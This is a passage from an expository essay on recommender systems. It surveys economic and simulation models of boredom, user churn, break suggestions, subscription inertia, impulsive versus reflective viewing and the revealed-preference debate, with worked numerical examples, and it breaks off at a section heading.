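Better statistics might not help the curator either. According to *Which misspecifications persist*, a paper in economic theory, a rival model can displace a steady state only if it better explains the data generated in that state. An engineer who suspected that familiarity mattered could fit a model that included it to the platform's recent logs and find that it predicted no more accurately than the old one.

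The platform's older logs are more useful. In the example, they show rock falling from 1.0 to 0.6 over three years of heavy play, which a fixed quality can't explain. But a curator could attribute the decline to rock getting worse. Knight suggests that the film industry similarly kept making the superhero films that had sold until audiences tired of them, and notes that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film took more than $700 million. Either boredom or a run of weaker films would explain that, and box-office totals can't show which it was.

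### Why worse predictions can help

Knight's most surprising result is that a less accurate recommender can leave listeners better off. Moderate prediction errors act as unplanned exploration, giving listeners a break from overplayed content and time to develop a taste for unfamiliar content. Larger errors do harm because the curator makes less and less use of its information. Listeners' long-run welfare therefore also follows an inverted U as noise increases.

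The example can reproduce this if the curator chooses at random for some share of plays and plays the current favourite the rest of the time. The last column adds seven more styles that are exactly as dull as easy listening.

| Share of plays chosen at random | Long-run enjoyment, 3 styles | Long-run enjoyment, 10 styles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
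| 60% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.60 |

A little noise achieves nothing here, because the random plays mostly replace easy listening and rock stays as stale as before. With three styles and 60% noise, hip-hop gets a fifth of all plays, enough for it to give 0.78. With ten styles it gets only 6% and gives 0.54, still less than easy listening gives. Nearly all of the benefit in the larger catalogue comes from resting rock. With either catalogue, noise falls short of the 1.0 that a good plan would deliver, so it is useful mainly as a crude substitute when the curator can't or won't plan.

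Knight finds that larger catalogues make the underlying problem worse for another reason. With more familiar content to rotate, a platform can keep listeners reasonably satisfied without introducing anything new, and good but unfamiliar content stays undiscovered while every standard measure looks healthy. In the example, relieving boredom this way weakens the incentive to develop a new taste, because it improves the alternative. An equal split between rock and hip-hop needs an effective horizon of 14 weeks to be worthwhile compared with the stale mix worth 0.60, but about 43 weeks compared with the better rotation worth 0.83.

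Knight proposes three remedies: longer evaluation periods, models in which familiarity depends on the platform's own past choices, and a commitment to explore more than seems worthwhile in any single test. The short-sighted curator needs the longer evaluation periods, while the curator whose model treats quality as fixed first needs a model that accounts for familiarity. The extra exploration would help both.

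### If tastes change in some other way

These results depend on the inverted U. Curmei and colleagues simulated how the same recommenders affect users under three other psychological assumptions, and each assumption produced a different long-run pattern. In their simulations, a user's tastes and each item's features are points in the same space, and a user rates an item higher the better it matches their tastes.

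The first assumption is mere exposure alone, the rule used for cricket. If the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's tastes settle on one item, which the recommender shows repeatedly. If it favours high-rated items but chooses partly at random, tastes drift around the whole space without settling.

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and disappointment. In Curmei and colleagues' model of it, users move towards content that turns out better than they expect and away from content that turns out worse. A recommender that always picks the best match pleases the user at first, and the user's expectations rise. Eventually an item falls slightly short. The user then likes that kind of content less, so the next item disappoints more, and interest collapses. Once expectations have fallen far enough, other content exceeds them and the cycle begins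 again. The researchers found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, and they suggest that their formula may be at fault.

Under hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return to their usual level, tastes go back to a fixed baseline whatever the recommender does. When the simulation combined this with mere exposure, tastes still shifted but stayed closer to the baseline.

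What a short horizon misses depends on which of these assumptions holds. If tastes always return to a baseline that recommendations can't affect, a curator loses nothing by looking only at today, because recommending hip-hop now would bring no later benefit. With mere exposure alone, neglecting hip-hop does harm but overplaying rock does not. Both are harmful only under something like the inverted U. Sguerra and colleagues criticise the mere-exposure rule for leaving out saturation and for making every new interest displace an old one, when a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. In their own model, familiarity grows separately for each song and fades with time.

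Curmei and colleagues also give a reason not to judge remedies by the variety of what people consume. They designed a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which the user's tastes last moved. With mere exposure, it achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender, but by shifting users' tastes as fast as it could. A platform that followed Knight's advice might produce similar figures, so those figures alone wouldn't distinguish it from a platform that was shifting tastes in this way.

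Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, model musical taste as a learning process that balances the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. In their simulations, algorithmic curation reduces the diversity of what people hear only once it passes a sharp threshold. If that is right, a platform that gradually increased personalisation might see little change in diversity in test after test, then a sudden drop. They compare the model with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but the four countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of algorithms.

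Di Matteo and Sacco conclude that people's choices don't reliably show how well a cultural market serves them, because their listeners also adapt to a poor selection and come to prefer it. Knight's overfed listeners get bored and their engagement falls, but listeners who have adapted show no such drop.

### What data would settle it

Knight's results come from proofs and from simulations with 1,000 trials, not from data on real listeners. Dolan describes two ways to test Knight's predictions. Researchers could compare how quickly people tire of a genre with highly personalised recommendations and with more random or human-curated ones. They could also look in streaming histories for faster burnout after services introduced precise targeting. Both comparisons have weaknesses, since people choose which service to use and much else changed over the same years.

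Randomised experiments would be more convincing. To test for staleness, a platform could stop recommending a heavily played style to a random group of its fans for a few months and then bring it back. If quality is fixed, they should respond as they did before, but if the style was stale, they should enjoy it more than fans who had no break. A test for slow appreciation would take longer. The platform would have to regularly recommend a style to a random group of users who initially dislike it, and continue for years despite lower engagement. Few platforms would agree to that, particularly those with short planning horizons.

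## When users can leave and come back

In Knight's model, a listener who gets sick of rock keeps listening anyway. Real users can close the app and stay away for a week or for good, and the platform earns nothing from them while they are gone. A patient platform therefore has a reason not to annoy users, though a stronger one for some than for others.

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) describes the trade-off with two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is engaging now but gradually reduces later engagement, while "Kale" is less attractive but gradually increases it. Both work by slowly changing the user's satisfaction, which the platform can't observe. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model of this kind in which users can also leave and return.

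### Revenue now or another visit

The platform in this model maximises revenue, not engagement. At each visit it picks an item i, which earns revenue R_i and changes the user's satisfaction by E_i. These two effects can conflict. For example, a page crowded with advertisements might earn high revenue but reduce satisfaction. Satisfaction, x, is the running total of the changes E_i and is the model's state.

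A user who visited in the last period visits again with probability f(x), which never falls as x rises. For a user who stayed away, the probability is (1 − c)·f(x), where the friction c is between 0 and 1. When c = 0, an absence doesn't affect the chance of a visit, and when c = 1, a user who misses one period never returns. The platform can't show an absent user anything, so their satisfaction doesn't change while they are away.

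With discount factor g, the platform maximises the expected discounted sum of revenue, and a period without a visit earns nothing.

Friction depends on the app and its surroundings. It is probably lower for an app that can send notifications than for a website that can't, and a strong competitor raises it.

### A discount rate that varies with satisfaction

The discounted sum is awkward to maximise because nobody knows when the user will visit. Calvano and colleagues get around the problem by counting visits instead of periods. If the next visit comes W periods after this one, the platform multiplies its revenue by g^W. The average of that weight is

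g·f + g·(1 − f) · g·q / (1 − g + g·q), where q = (1 − c)·f.

The first term covers a user who comes back in the next period. The second covers a user who misses that period and then returns with probability q in each later period. Calvano and colleagues write the whole expression as g·f̃(x) and call f̃ the modified demand function.

By their theorem, the platform's objective equals the expected sum of revenue over visits, with each visit's revenue multiplied by g·f̃(x) once for every gap between visits so far. A platform whose users can leave and come back therefore faces the same problem as one whose users always return, except that its discount factor rises with user satisfaction.

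With a daily discount factor of 0.95 and no friction, the average weight on the next visit is 0.919 for a user who visits on 60% of days, which gives an effective horizon of 12.4 visits. For a user who visits on 90% of days, the weight is 0.945 and the horizon is 18.1 visits. Dissatisfied users visit less often, so the platform gives their future visits less weight and has a stronger incentive to take what revenue it can now.

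### Where the platform stops

The best policy has a simple structure in what Calvano and colleagues call the linear case. Items lie on a scale, and each step along it adds a fixed amount of revenue and takes away the same amount of satisfaction. The probability of a visit is constant over ranges of satisfaction and jumps between them.

Under the best policy, satisfaction moves in only one direction. It either reaches and stays at a level where the chance of a visit jumps, or falls without limit because the platform shows the highest-revenue item at every visit.

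If the platform held satisfaction in the middle of a flat stretch, it could lower satisfaction to the bottom of that stretch and earn more revenue without losing any visits. Raising satisfaction above the highest jump is wasteful for the same reason. If a higher level takes several visits to reach, the platform makes any partial concession first and the full-sized ones afterwards, because it discounts later costs more heavily.

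The platform therefore gives users just enough satisfaction to secure a given rate of visits. The risk of losing them keeps it from offering less, but gives it no reason to offer more. If visits rose smoothly with satisfaction instead of in steps, there would be no exact stopping points, but the platform would still value each improvement only for the visits it brings.

### A social media app with three plans

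An example in the paper's appendix shows how the pieces fit together. A user's interest in an app starts at 0. Below 0 they never open it, from 0 up to 6 they open it on 60% of days, and from 6 upwards on 90% of days. Items run from −6 to 6. Item i earns 1 + i and changes interest by −i, and the discount factor is 0.95 per day. Given the structure of the best policy, only three plans are worth considering:

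- **Squeeze:** show item 6 once and earn 7. Interest drops to −6 and the user never comes back.
- **Hold:** show item 0 at every visit, earning 1 each time from a user who visits on 60% of days.
- **Build:** show item −6 once, at a loss of 5, which raises interest to 6. Then show item 0 and earn 1 per visit from a user who visits on 90% of days.

Without friction, Hold is worth 1 + 0.6 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1 + 0.6 × 19 = 12.4. Build is worth −5 + 0.9 × 19 = 12.1, so the app chooses Hold.

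Calvano and colleagues then suppose that competitors start serving more addictive content. A day away from the app now halves the chance that the user opens it the next day, to 30% or 45%. Under Hold, the average weight on the next visit falls to 0.893, so Hold is worth 9.37. Once interest is at 6, the weight is 0.940 and a stream of visits is worth 16.68, so Build is worth 10.68 after subtracting the 6 the app gives up at the start. The last column of the table extends the example to users who never return after a day away.

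| Plan | No friction | Chance of return halved | No return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hold | 12.4 | 9.37 | 2.33 |
| Build | 12.1 | 10.68 | 0.90 |
| Best plan | Hold | Build | Squeeze |

If the app kept using Hold after the change, use would fall from 60% of days to about 43%. Because the app switches to Build, use rises to about 82% of days, while the app's revenue falls from 12.4 to 10.68.

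Build initially trails Hold by only 0.3, so the app does better with Build once a day away cuts the chance of return by about 11%. But if the cut is more than about 85%, the app does best to squeeze the user and let them leave.

The app's choice also depends on its patience. Without friction, it squeezes if its discount factor is below 0.909, holds between 0.909 and 0.952, and builds above 0.952. At 0.92, halving the chance of return makes Hold worth 6.15 and Build worth 4.54, both less than Squeeze, so the app switches from Hold to Squeeze. The same friction leads a slightly more patient app to invest in its users instead.

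### Why friction can raise engagement

Friction in returning lowers the value of every plan that keeps the user, but the loss is smaller when the user leaves less often. Halving the chance of return lowers the app's value by 3.03 under Hold but by only 1.42 under Build, which has fewer absences.

Calvano and colleagues express this through the modified demand elasticity,

d/dx log f̃(x),

which is the proportional rise in the modified demand function for a small rise in satisfaction. The ordinary elasticity would use f in place of f̃ and would miss the effect. In the example, f rises by half between the two levels of interest, from 60% to 90%, with or without friction. But f̃ rises by only 2.8% without friction, when even the less interested user is soon back, and by 5.2% when the chance of return is halved.

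If each visit earns 1, an endless stream of visits is worth 1/(1 − g·f̃). The gain from a little more satisfaction is then

[1/(1 − g·f̃)]² · g·f̃ · d/dx log f̃.

Friction shrinks the first two factors and raises the elasticity. A little more friction increases the product when f·(2 − c·g) is greater than 1. With almost no friction, this holds for anyone who visits more than half the time. At g = 0.95, the required visit rate is about 66% when c = 0.5 and about 95% when leaving is permanent. More friction can therefore improve treatment only for regular users.

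Another of the paper's examples shows how much the length of measurement matters. When departure is permanent, the platform invests enough to get an expected 63.4 visits in the first 100 periods, compared with 60.4 when there is no friction. But every user who can leave permanently eventually does, and from about the 112th period the expected total is lower than it would be without friction.

More engagement isn't necessarily good for the user either. The model uses the same formulas whether it describes people at the top level as "enthusiastic" about the app, as in one version, or "addicted" to it, as in the social media example.

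### Users whom the threat of leaving doesn't protect

Even a patient platform has little reason to look after users whose satisfaction is extremely high or extremely low. Calvano and colleagues prove that showing these users the highest-revenue item next is at least very close to optimal. Devoted users won't leave over one bad visit, and one good visit won't win back people who have nearly left. The threat of leaving gives the platform a reason to look after the users in between, whose visits respond to how it treats them.

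Another of their theorems gives a condition under which the platform must keep a user's satisfaction above a chosen level most of the time. The user's lifetime value has to be large enough relative to the inverse of the modified demand elasticity at that level. A user who brings in little revenue gets this protection only if a small improvement makes them much more likely to visit. The theorem leaves out constants that depend on the available content, so it shows which factors matter but doesn't give a figure a regulator could apply.

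The platform also has to detect that it is losing users, which is harder in practice than in the model. Wang and colleagues studied low-engagement users at Pinterest and found that only about 4% went on to sustained higher use. Several shallow signals that seemed to predict this change reversed sign once the researchers controlled for how many items each user had seen.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an attempt to keep users from leaving a job-matching site. Ranking to maximise total matches was bad for retention because people with too few matches tended to leave. The researchers gave users at risk of leaving a small boost in the ranking. Fewer users left, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

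### Suggesting a break

If too much use wears people out, a platform that wants them back might do well to send them away for a while. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The user's rate of visits, v, plays the predator and their interest, z, plays the prey. Visits grow when interest is high, but they also use it up. If the platform answers a share p of visits with a suggestion to take a break,

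dv/dt = −a·v + b·(1 − p)·z·v

dz/dt = k·z·(1 − z) − d·(1 − p)·z·v

Here a is the rate at which the habit of visiting decays, b is the pull of the recommendations, k is how fast interest recovers and d is how fast visits drain it. Left alone, the system settles at a visit rate of

v = (k/d) · 1/(1 − p) · [1 − (a/b)/(1 − p)],

or at zero if that is negative. The share of breaks that maximises visits is 1 − 2a/b, or none at all if the pull of the recommendations is less than twice the decay.

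If the pull is four times the decay, the best policy suggests a break at half of all visits. Interest settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the visit rate rises by a third, from 0.75 to 1 in units of k/d. A myopic policy would never suggest a break, because a break always reduces immediate engagement.

However, Saig and Rosenfeld's measure of engagement appears to include visits at which the user gets a break and no content. The number of items the platform serves is (1 − p)·v, which falls from 0.75 to 0.5 in this example, so people open the app more often but consume less. In their formula, more breaks always mean fewer items in the long run. That may suit users, but a platform that earns money from each item shown would earn less.

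In simulations built on film ratings, the learned schedule of breaks raised engagement by 5.98% over a policy without breaks. A simpler rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit raised it by 5.74% with the best limit chosen in hindsight, but a slightly lower limit reduced engagement. The simulated users followed a version of the same model, so the result shows that the method can find a good schedule if people behave this way, but it isn't evidence that real people do.

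### Does coming back mean being satisfied?

Saig and Rosenfeld "posit a tight connection between long-term engagement and user well-being". *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* likewise states that higher retention at Netflix "should reflect greater consumer welfare", though its authors decline to make precise claims about welfare. The idea is attractive because tricking people into coming back for a year seems harder than tricking them into a click.

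Long-run engagement tracks user utility only if the platform maximises return visits themselves and leaving is a sign of failure. The app in the example maximises revenue instead, and at g = 0.95 without friction it gets visits on 60% of days when it could get them on 90%. Leaving isn't a sign of failure when someone quits a job site because they found a job.

Staying also has to be a choice. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a US payment card network to study ten services that renew automatically. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber usually has to enter new details to keep the service. Retention fell sharply in that month at all ten services. In a model where inertia comes from inattention, subscribers have an estimated 18% chance, on average, of making an active decision in an ordinary month. Compared with full attention, this inertia raises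 sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% to more than 200%. In a model where inertia comes from the nuisance of cancelling, the average increase is 120%.

These figures don't account for effects on who subscribes in the first place. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment in which fewer people signed up for a newspaper subscription when it renewed automatically, so some people anticipate their own inertia. The problem is also smaller for a free app, which people have to open each time. But a subscription service that judges its recommender by retention is partly measuring how many subscribers forget to cancel.

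*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that a lack of alternatives can bring people back, as well as habit and compulsion. A platform can even make the alternatives worse.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, whose answers could earn or cost them real money. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. But the same users would have paid $24 on average for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to be off TikTok for those four weeks. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out.

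The exact amounts call for some caution because college students aren't typical users and different ways of asking gave different results. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although TikTok users had offered to pay more than Instagram users to be rid of theirs. Part of the difference may be that the offers were for four weeks off on one campus, not for a world without the app.

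Still, the gap between $55 and −$24 is too wide to be explained by wording, and it shows that retention doesn't reliably indicate satisfaction, even among people who make deliberate choices. These students return because staying away gets worse as more of their friends join. In the terms of Calvano and colleagues' model, the chance of a visit rises while satisfaction does not. A platform could deliberately produce the same effect, and improve its retention figures, by adding features that remind absent users what their friends are doing without them.

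## Impulsive use and considered preferences

The students in that experiment had thought about whether to stay, but much viewing involves less thought. Someone opens an app at midnight, decides to stop after one more video, and is still watching an hour later. This can happen without a habit stock or pressure from friends.

### One more video

Ordinary impatience doesn't explain it either. A person with a constant discount factor compares Tuesday with Wednesday in the same way on Monday as on Tuesday, so unless something changes they carry out Monday's plan. Plans break when the present moment gets extra weight. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), models this present bias by giving payoffs now, one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on the weights

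1, bd, bd², bd³, …

Here d is an ordinary discount factor (written g in earlier sections), and b is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of every future period. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. When two consecutive periods are both in the future, the later one counts d times as much as the earlier one. Once the earlier one arrives, the later one counts only bd times as much.

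Suppose that each video after midnight gives a user 3 units of enjoyment while it plays and takes away 4 units through tiredness the next day. Let b be ½ and d be 1. Watching a video now is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so the user watches it. The next video is still in the future, so its enjoyment and the tiredness it causes both get half weight, and it is worth ½ × (3 − 4) = −½. The user therefore plans to stop after the current one. But when the next video comes up, it is also worth 1, so the user watches it. After six videos, the user has planned to stop six times and, if the present and future are weighted equally, is 6 units worse off than if they had gone to bed.

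The "present" in this example lasts only a few minutes, and there is some evidence that it can be that short. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 60% of very thirsty people chose some juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller one. In another experiment, 66% of people picking a film for the same night chose something low-brow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. When they picked for the following week, 37% did.

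People also differ in whether they foresee the problem. If opening the app will lead to six videos, then opening it is worth 1 for the first and −½ for each of the other five, or −1.5 in all. A sophisticated user, in economists' terms, foresees this and leaves the app closed. A naive user expects to watch one video, values that at 1, and opens the app. Many people seem to be naive about themselves in particular. In an experiment by Fedyk that Laibson cites, participants behaved as if b were 0.82, but estimated it at 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves.

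### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model this kind of conflict during a session on a platform. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. In both decisions, it takes into account what the impulsive self will do. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

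The model has four parameters:

- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is the value of the outside option, meaning whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

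A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested. Its interest ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which makes the average number p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item gives the user nothing and costs W. Therefore

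expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second expression is negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The platform then finds content that is increasingly moreish but otherwise the same.

| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Session length | User utility |
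|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | – | 0 (never opens the app) | 0 |

Sessions could also reach eight items because the content got better. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user wants eight items and gets utility of 8. The platform sees sessions lengthen by 60% in both cases, but here utility has risen by 60% instead of falling by 60%.

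Even a well-meaning platform goes wrong if it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would promote the same content, because it would also have to rely on behaviour.

### Growth before an exit

The longest sessions in the table come just before the user gives up the app. Whenever only moreishness varies, the value of p that maximises session length leaves the user with utility of exactly zero. A platform that raised p in small steps would see sessions lengthen each time and then lose the user.

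A platform that foresaw users leaving would not serve them much better. It would stop just short of driving them away, leaving a visit barely worthwhile, much as the platform in Calvano and colleagues' model gives users just enough satisfaction to secure their visits.

When there are many users, they don't all leave at the same value of p, because those with better outside options leave first. Take three groups of equal size whose outside options are worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per item. When p is 0, everyone watches five items per session. When p is 0.8, the group with the best outside option has left and the other two groups watch nine items per session. Total viewing is up by 20%, although a third of the users have left and total utility has fallen by more than half. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of users as well as session length. If sessions get longer while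 the number of users falls, the content is probably moreish.

This warning depends on users being able to forecast their own behaviour. Someone who always expects to watch five items but watches ten may keep coming back long after the visits stop being worthwhile. If most people are as naive about themselves as Fedyk's participants, a platform could push p well past the point where the model predicts that users will leave, and see nothing wrong in its figures.

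### Chips and salad

Content rarely becomes more gripping without changing in other ways. Suppose that more gripping videos are also better, so that v = 2 + p, with q and W as before. As p rises from zero, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 while the average session grows from 5 items to 6.2. Utility then falls, reaching zero when sessions average 14.5 items. Sessions lengthen throughout, so their length alone doesn't show where utility starts to fall.

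Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, like potato chips, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If a platform's content is like salad, with no item very moreish and all items about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

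Most platforms carry both kinds of content. In the model, a random mixture of content types behaves like a single type with the average p, q and v. Suppose gossip clips have p = 0.9, science clips have p = 0, and the two are otherwise alike. An all-gossip feed adds nine unwanted items to each session. Replacing one clip in ten with science cuts this to about 4.3, because every science clip lets the reflective self leave. With the values of v, q and W in the table, a user who would never have opened the all-gossip app would open the mixed one.

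A reminder to take a break works in a similar way. If many people leave as soon as they see one, the content had probably hooked them, whereas if hardly anyone leaves, they were probably still interested. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they actually stayed. The difference is an estimate of p/(1 − p), but a platform shouldn't simply minimise it, since it is also zero when nobody visits.

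Letting users pick from a menu gives limited protection against impulsive use. Having to choose interrupts impulsive use, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt the user. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of tempting the user, a page of ten has about a 65% chance. More choice can still help, since it also gives users better options when they choose reflectively.

Users could do more to correct the algorithm if they had an easy way to object. In Shirali's model, a user steers the algorithm by refusing tempting items. Suppose a tempting item gives the user a reward of 0.8 and a better one gives 1. If enough other users like the tempting type, refusing it is worthwhile only for a user with an effective horizon of more than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 recommendations. Shirali then adds a button whose only benefit is to show disinterest. A user who presses it can keep watching just under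 half of the tempting items and still convey disinterest to the algorithm. If pressing it reduces the user's reward by 0.05 and tempting items hold attention for twice as long as better ones, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25.

### Enrichment, temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay, whereas *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models what they choose. Choice matters more on services such as Netflix than in a social feed. A recommender that suggests only worthy films can fail because people don't watch them, and whether they do depends on what else they could be doing. One of the three researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

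In this model each item has two properties for a given user. Enrichment is what the item is really worth to them, and temptation is its immediate pull. The outside option has both properties too. The user picks whichever available option has the highest choice score,

c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation,

where c is a weight between 0 and 1. Afterwards they rate what they consumed using the same formula with a larger weight on enrichment, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. In the simulations by Anwar and colleagues, the weight on enrichment is typically about a quarter for choosing and three quarters for rating.

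This invented example uses those weights. A documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 1, a popular science show has 6 for both, and a cat video has enrichment 1 and temptation 9. One user would otherwise be gambling online (enrichment 0, temptation 7, choice score 5.25). Another would otherwise be revising for an exam (enrichment 10, temptation 1, choice score 3.25).

| What the platform recommends | Choice score | Rating score | Enrichment, would-be gambler | Enrichment, student |
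|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 2.75 | 6.25 | 0 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a recommender can show a gambler and a student a cat video, a popular science video or a documentary. A recommender trained on clicks shows both users the cat video, and one trained on ratings shows both the documentary. The best choice is popular science for the gambler and the documentary for the student, though the documentary suits the student only because it is too dull to keep them from studying. Recommending all three is as bad as recommending the cat video alone, because both users then pick the cat video. An extra option can therefore hurt users, whereas under revealed preference it can't, since they can ignore it.

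The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose calculates the chance that the user will choose each item over the outside option. It multiplies that chance by the item's enrichment, adds the chance of refusal times the average enrichment of the outside option, and recommends the item with the highest total. They prove that looking only one round ahead is optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. The result holds because, in the model, what users watch doesn't change their tastes. If watching popular science built up a habit stock, the recommender would need to plan further ahead, as in the cricket example.

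In practice the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation from what it showed each user, what they picked (or that they left) and how they rated it. People often pick cat videos but rate them poorly, and the platform can use the size of that gap to distinguish temptation from enrichment. With the weights above, a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 3 imply enrichment of 1 and temptation of 9. The real method also has to estimate the weights, so it searches for values of the weights, enrichment and temptation that together predict the ratings and choices well. The platform can't observe users' alternatives, so it would need a short survey to estimate the average enrichment of those alternatives.

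Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings, clicks, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate the properties from data. When the platform's content was on average better for users than their alternatives, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives.

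They also ran a test based on MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings, and their method again performed best. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices and assumed that the ratings measure pure enrichment. Both tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but neither gave its recommendations to real users.

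The method treats the pull of an outside option as unrelated to how good it is for the user, which looks like a risky simplification. If the most tempting alternatives, such as gambling, tend to be the worst for users, people who turn down a recommendation will on average end up with something worse than the method predicts.

### The objection from revealed preference

Both models give more weight to what users supposedly want on reflection than to what they do. Many economists would object that observers have no better standard than choice, a principle known as revealed preference. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a strict form of it in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economic data can at best reveal what somebody wants or has chosen in a particular situation. Choices can test a theory built on other evidence if it predicts new behaviour. Otherwise, Gul and Pesendorfer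 consider the addition "vacuous".

The two-self model predicts behaviour, such as sessions that lengthen before a user quits. But no choice the user makes could confirm its further claim that the reflective self is the real user. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this claim, arguing that it pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

The economist Bernheim argues, more moderately, that others should defer to a person's choice unless the person misunderstands what it will lead to. He doubts that people have one set of true preferences to uncover. He thinks they weigh up their feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may do so differently each time. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) classes one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is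 available. If someone picks a serious film for next week but a comedy for tonight, neither is clearly better by this criterion.

The drawback of that caution is that the criterion can't settle cases where people disagree with themselves. It still leaves some room to criticise a platform. A naive user who opens the app for one video has misunderstood what opening it will lead to, so Bernheim's test gives a reason not to defer to that choice. That reason is harder to apply to the decision to watch the next video, which the user may understand perfectly well.

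Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that nobody can judge welfare from choices alone. To conclude that a midnight viewer wants to be awake, an observer has to assume that the viewer isn't making a mistake. An observer who makes explicit assumptions about people's mistakes can use the same choices to infer both what people want and how they fail to get it. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues say that ranking by engagement isn't neutral, because a recommender has to serve either the user's impulsive self or their considered self. They suggest letting users choose a recommender at the start, and expect that users would always choose the one the paper proposes.

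That seems too optimistic, because naive users see no need for help. But it does point to people's choices to restrict themselves, the kind of evidence that a believer in revealed preference should find hardest to dismiss. Laibson cites a laboratory study in which 36% of participants were willing to use a device that stopped them surfing the web during a work task. In another study, 48 of 80 people committed in advance to an amount of work, though they were generally unwilling to pay to do so. Few companies sell such products. Laibson's explanation is that naive people don't expect to need them, so low demand doesn't show that self-control problems are rare.

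Someone who sets a time limit at noon and overrides it at midnight has made two choices, and a critic can ask why the first should take priority. One answer is that the user prefers the second only in the moment. In the example of the late-night videos, a user asked that morning, the day before or at any other time in advance would say they wanted to stop that night.

A person who rates an experience afterwards has the advantage of knowing what it was like. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes measuring what a user lost by following a recommendation, and notes that few studies do so. But hindsight has its own bias. When the late-night viewer gives a rating, the enjoyment is over and the tiredness is still to come, so the rating may be too harsh.

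Quitting is also a choice, but it has more than one explanation. A heavy user may delete an app because they could not otherwise stop using it, or because they got bored, like the overfed listeners in Knight's model. The length of their earlier sessions could help distinguish the two. Boredom should make sessions shorter before the user leaves, whereas in the two-self model rising moreishness makes them longer until the day the user leaves.

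## Several content types: learning tastes and shifting them

Someone joins a video platform and watches some comedy, some cricket and some cookery in the first week. A year later they watch almost nothing but comedy. Perhaps comedy grew on them, or perhaps they would have liked cookery best all along, but the platform showed them two cookery videos, got little response and stopped. The viewing logs could look much the same in both cases. If the platform missed an existing taste, it can correct this by showing cookery again, but a taste that has shifted may take as long to shift back as it took to change.

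### A niche that the platform never tries

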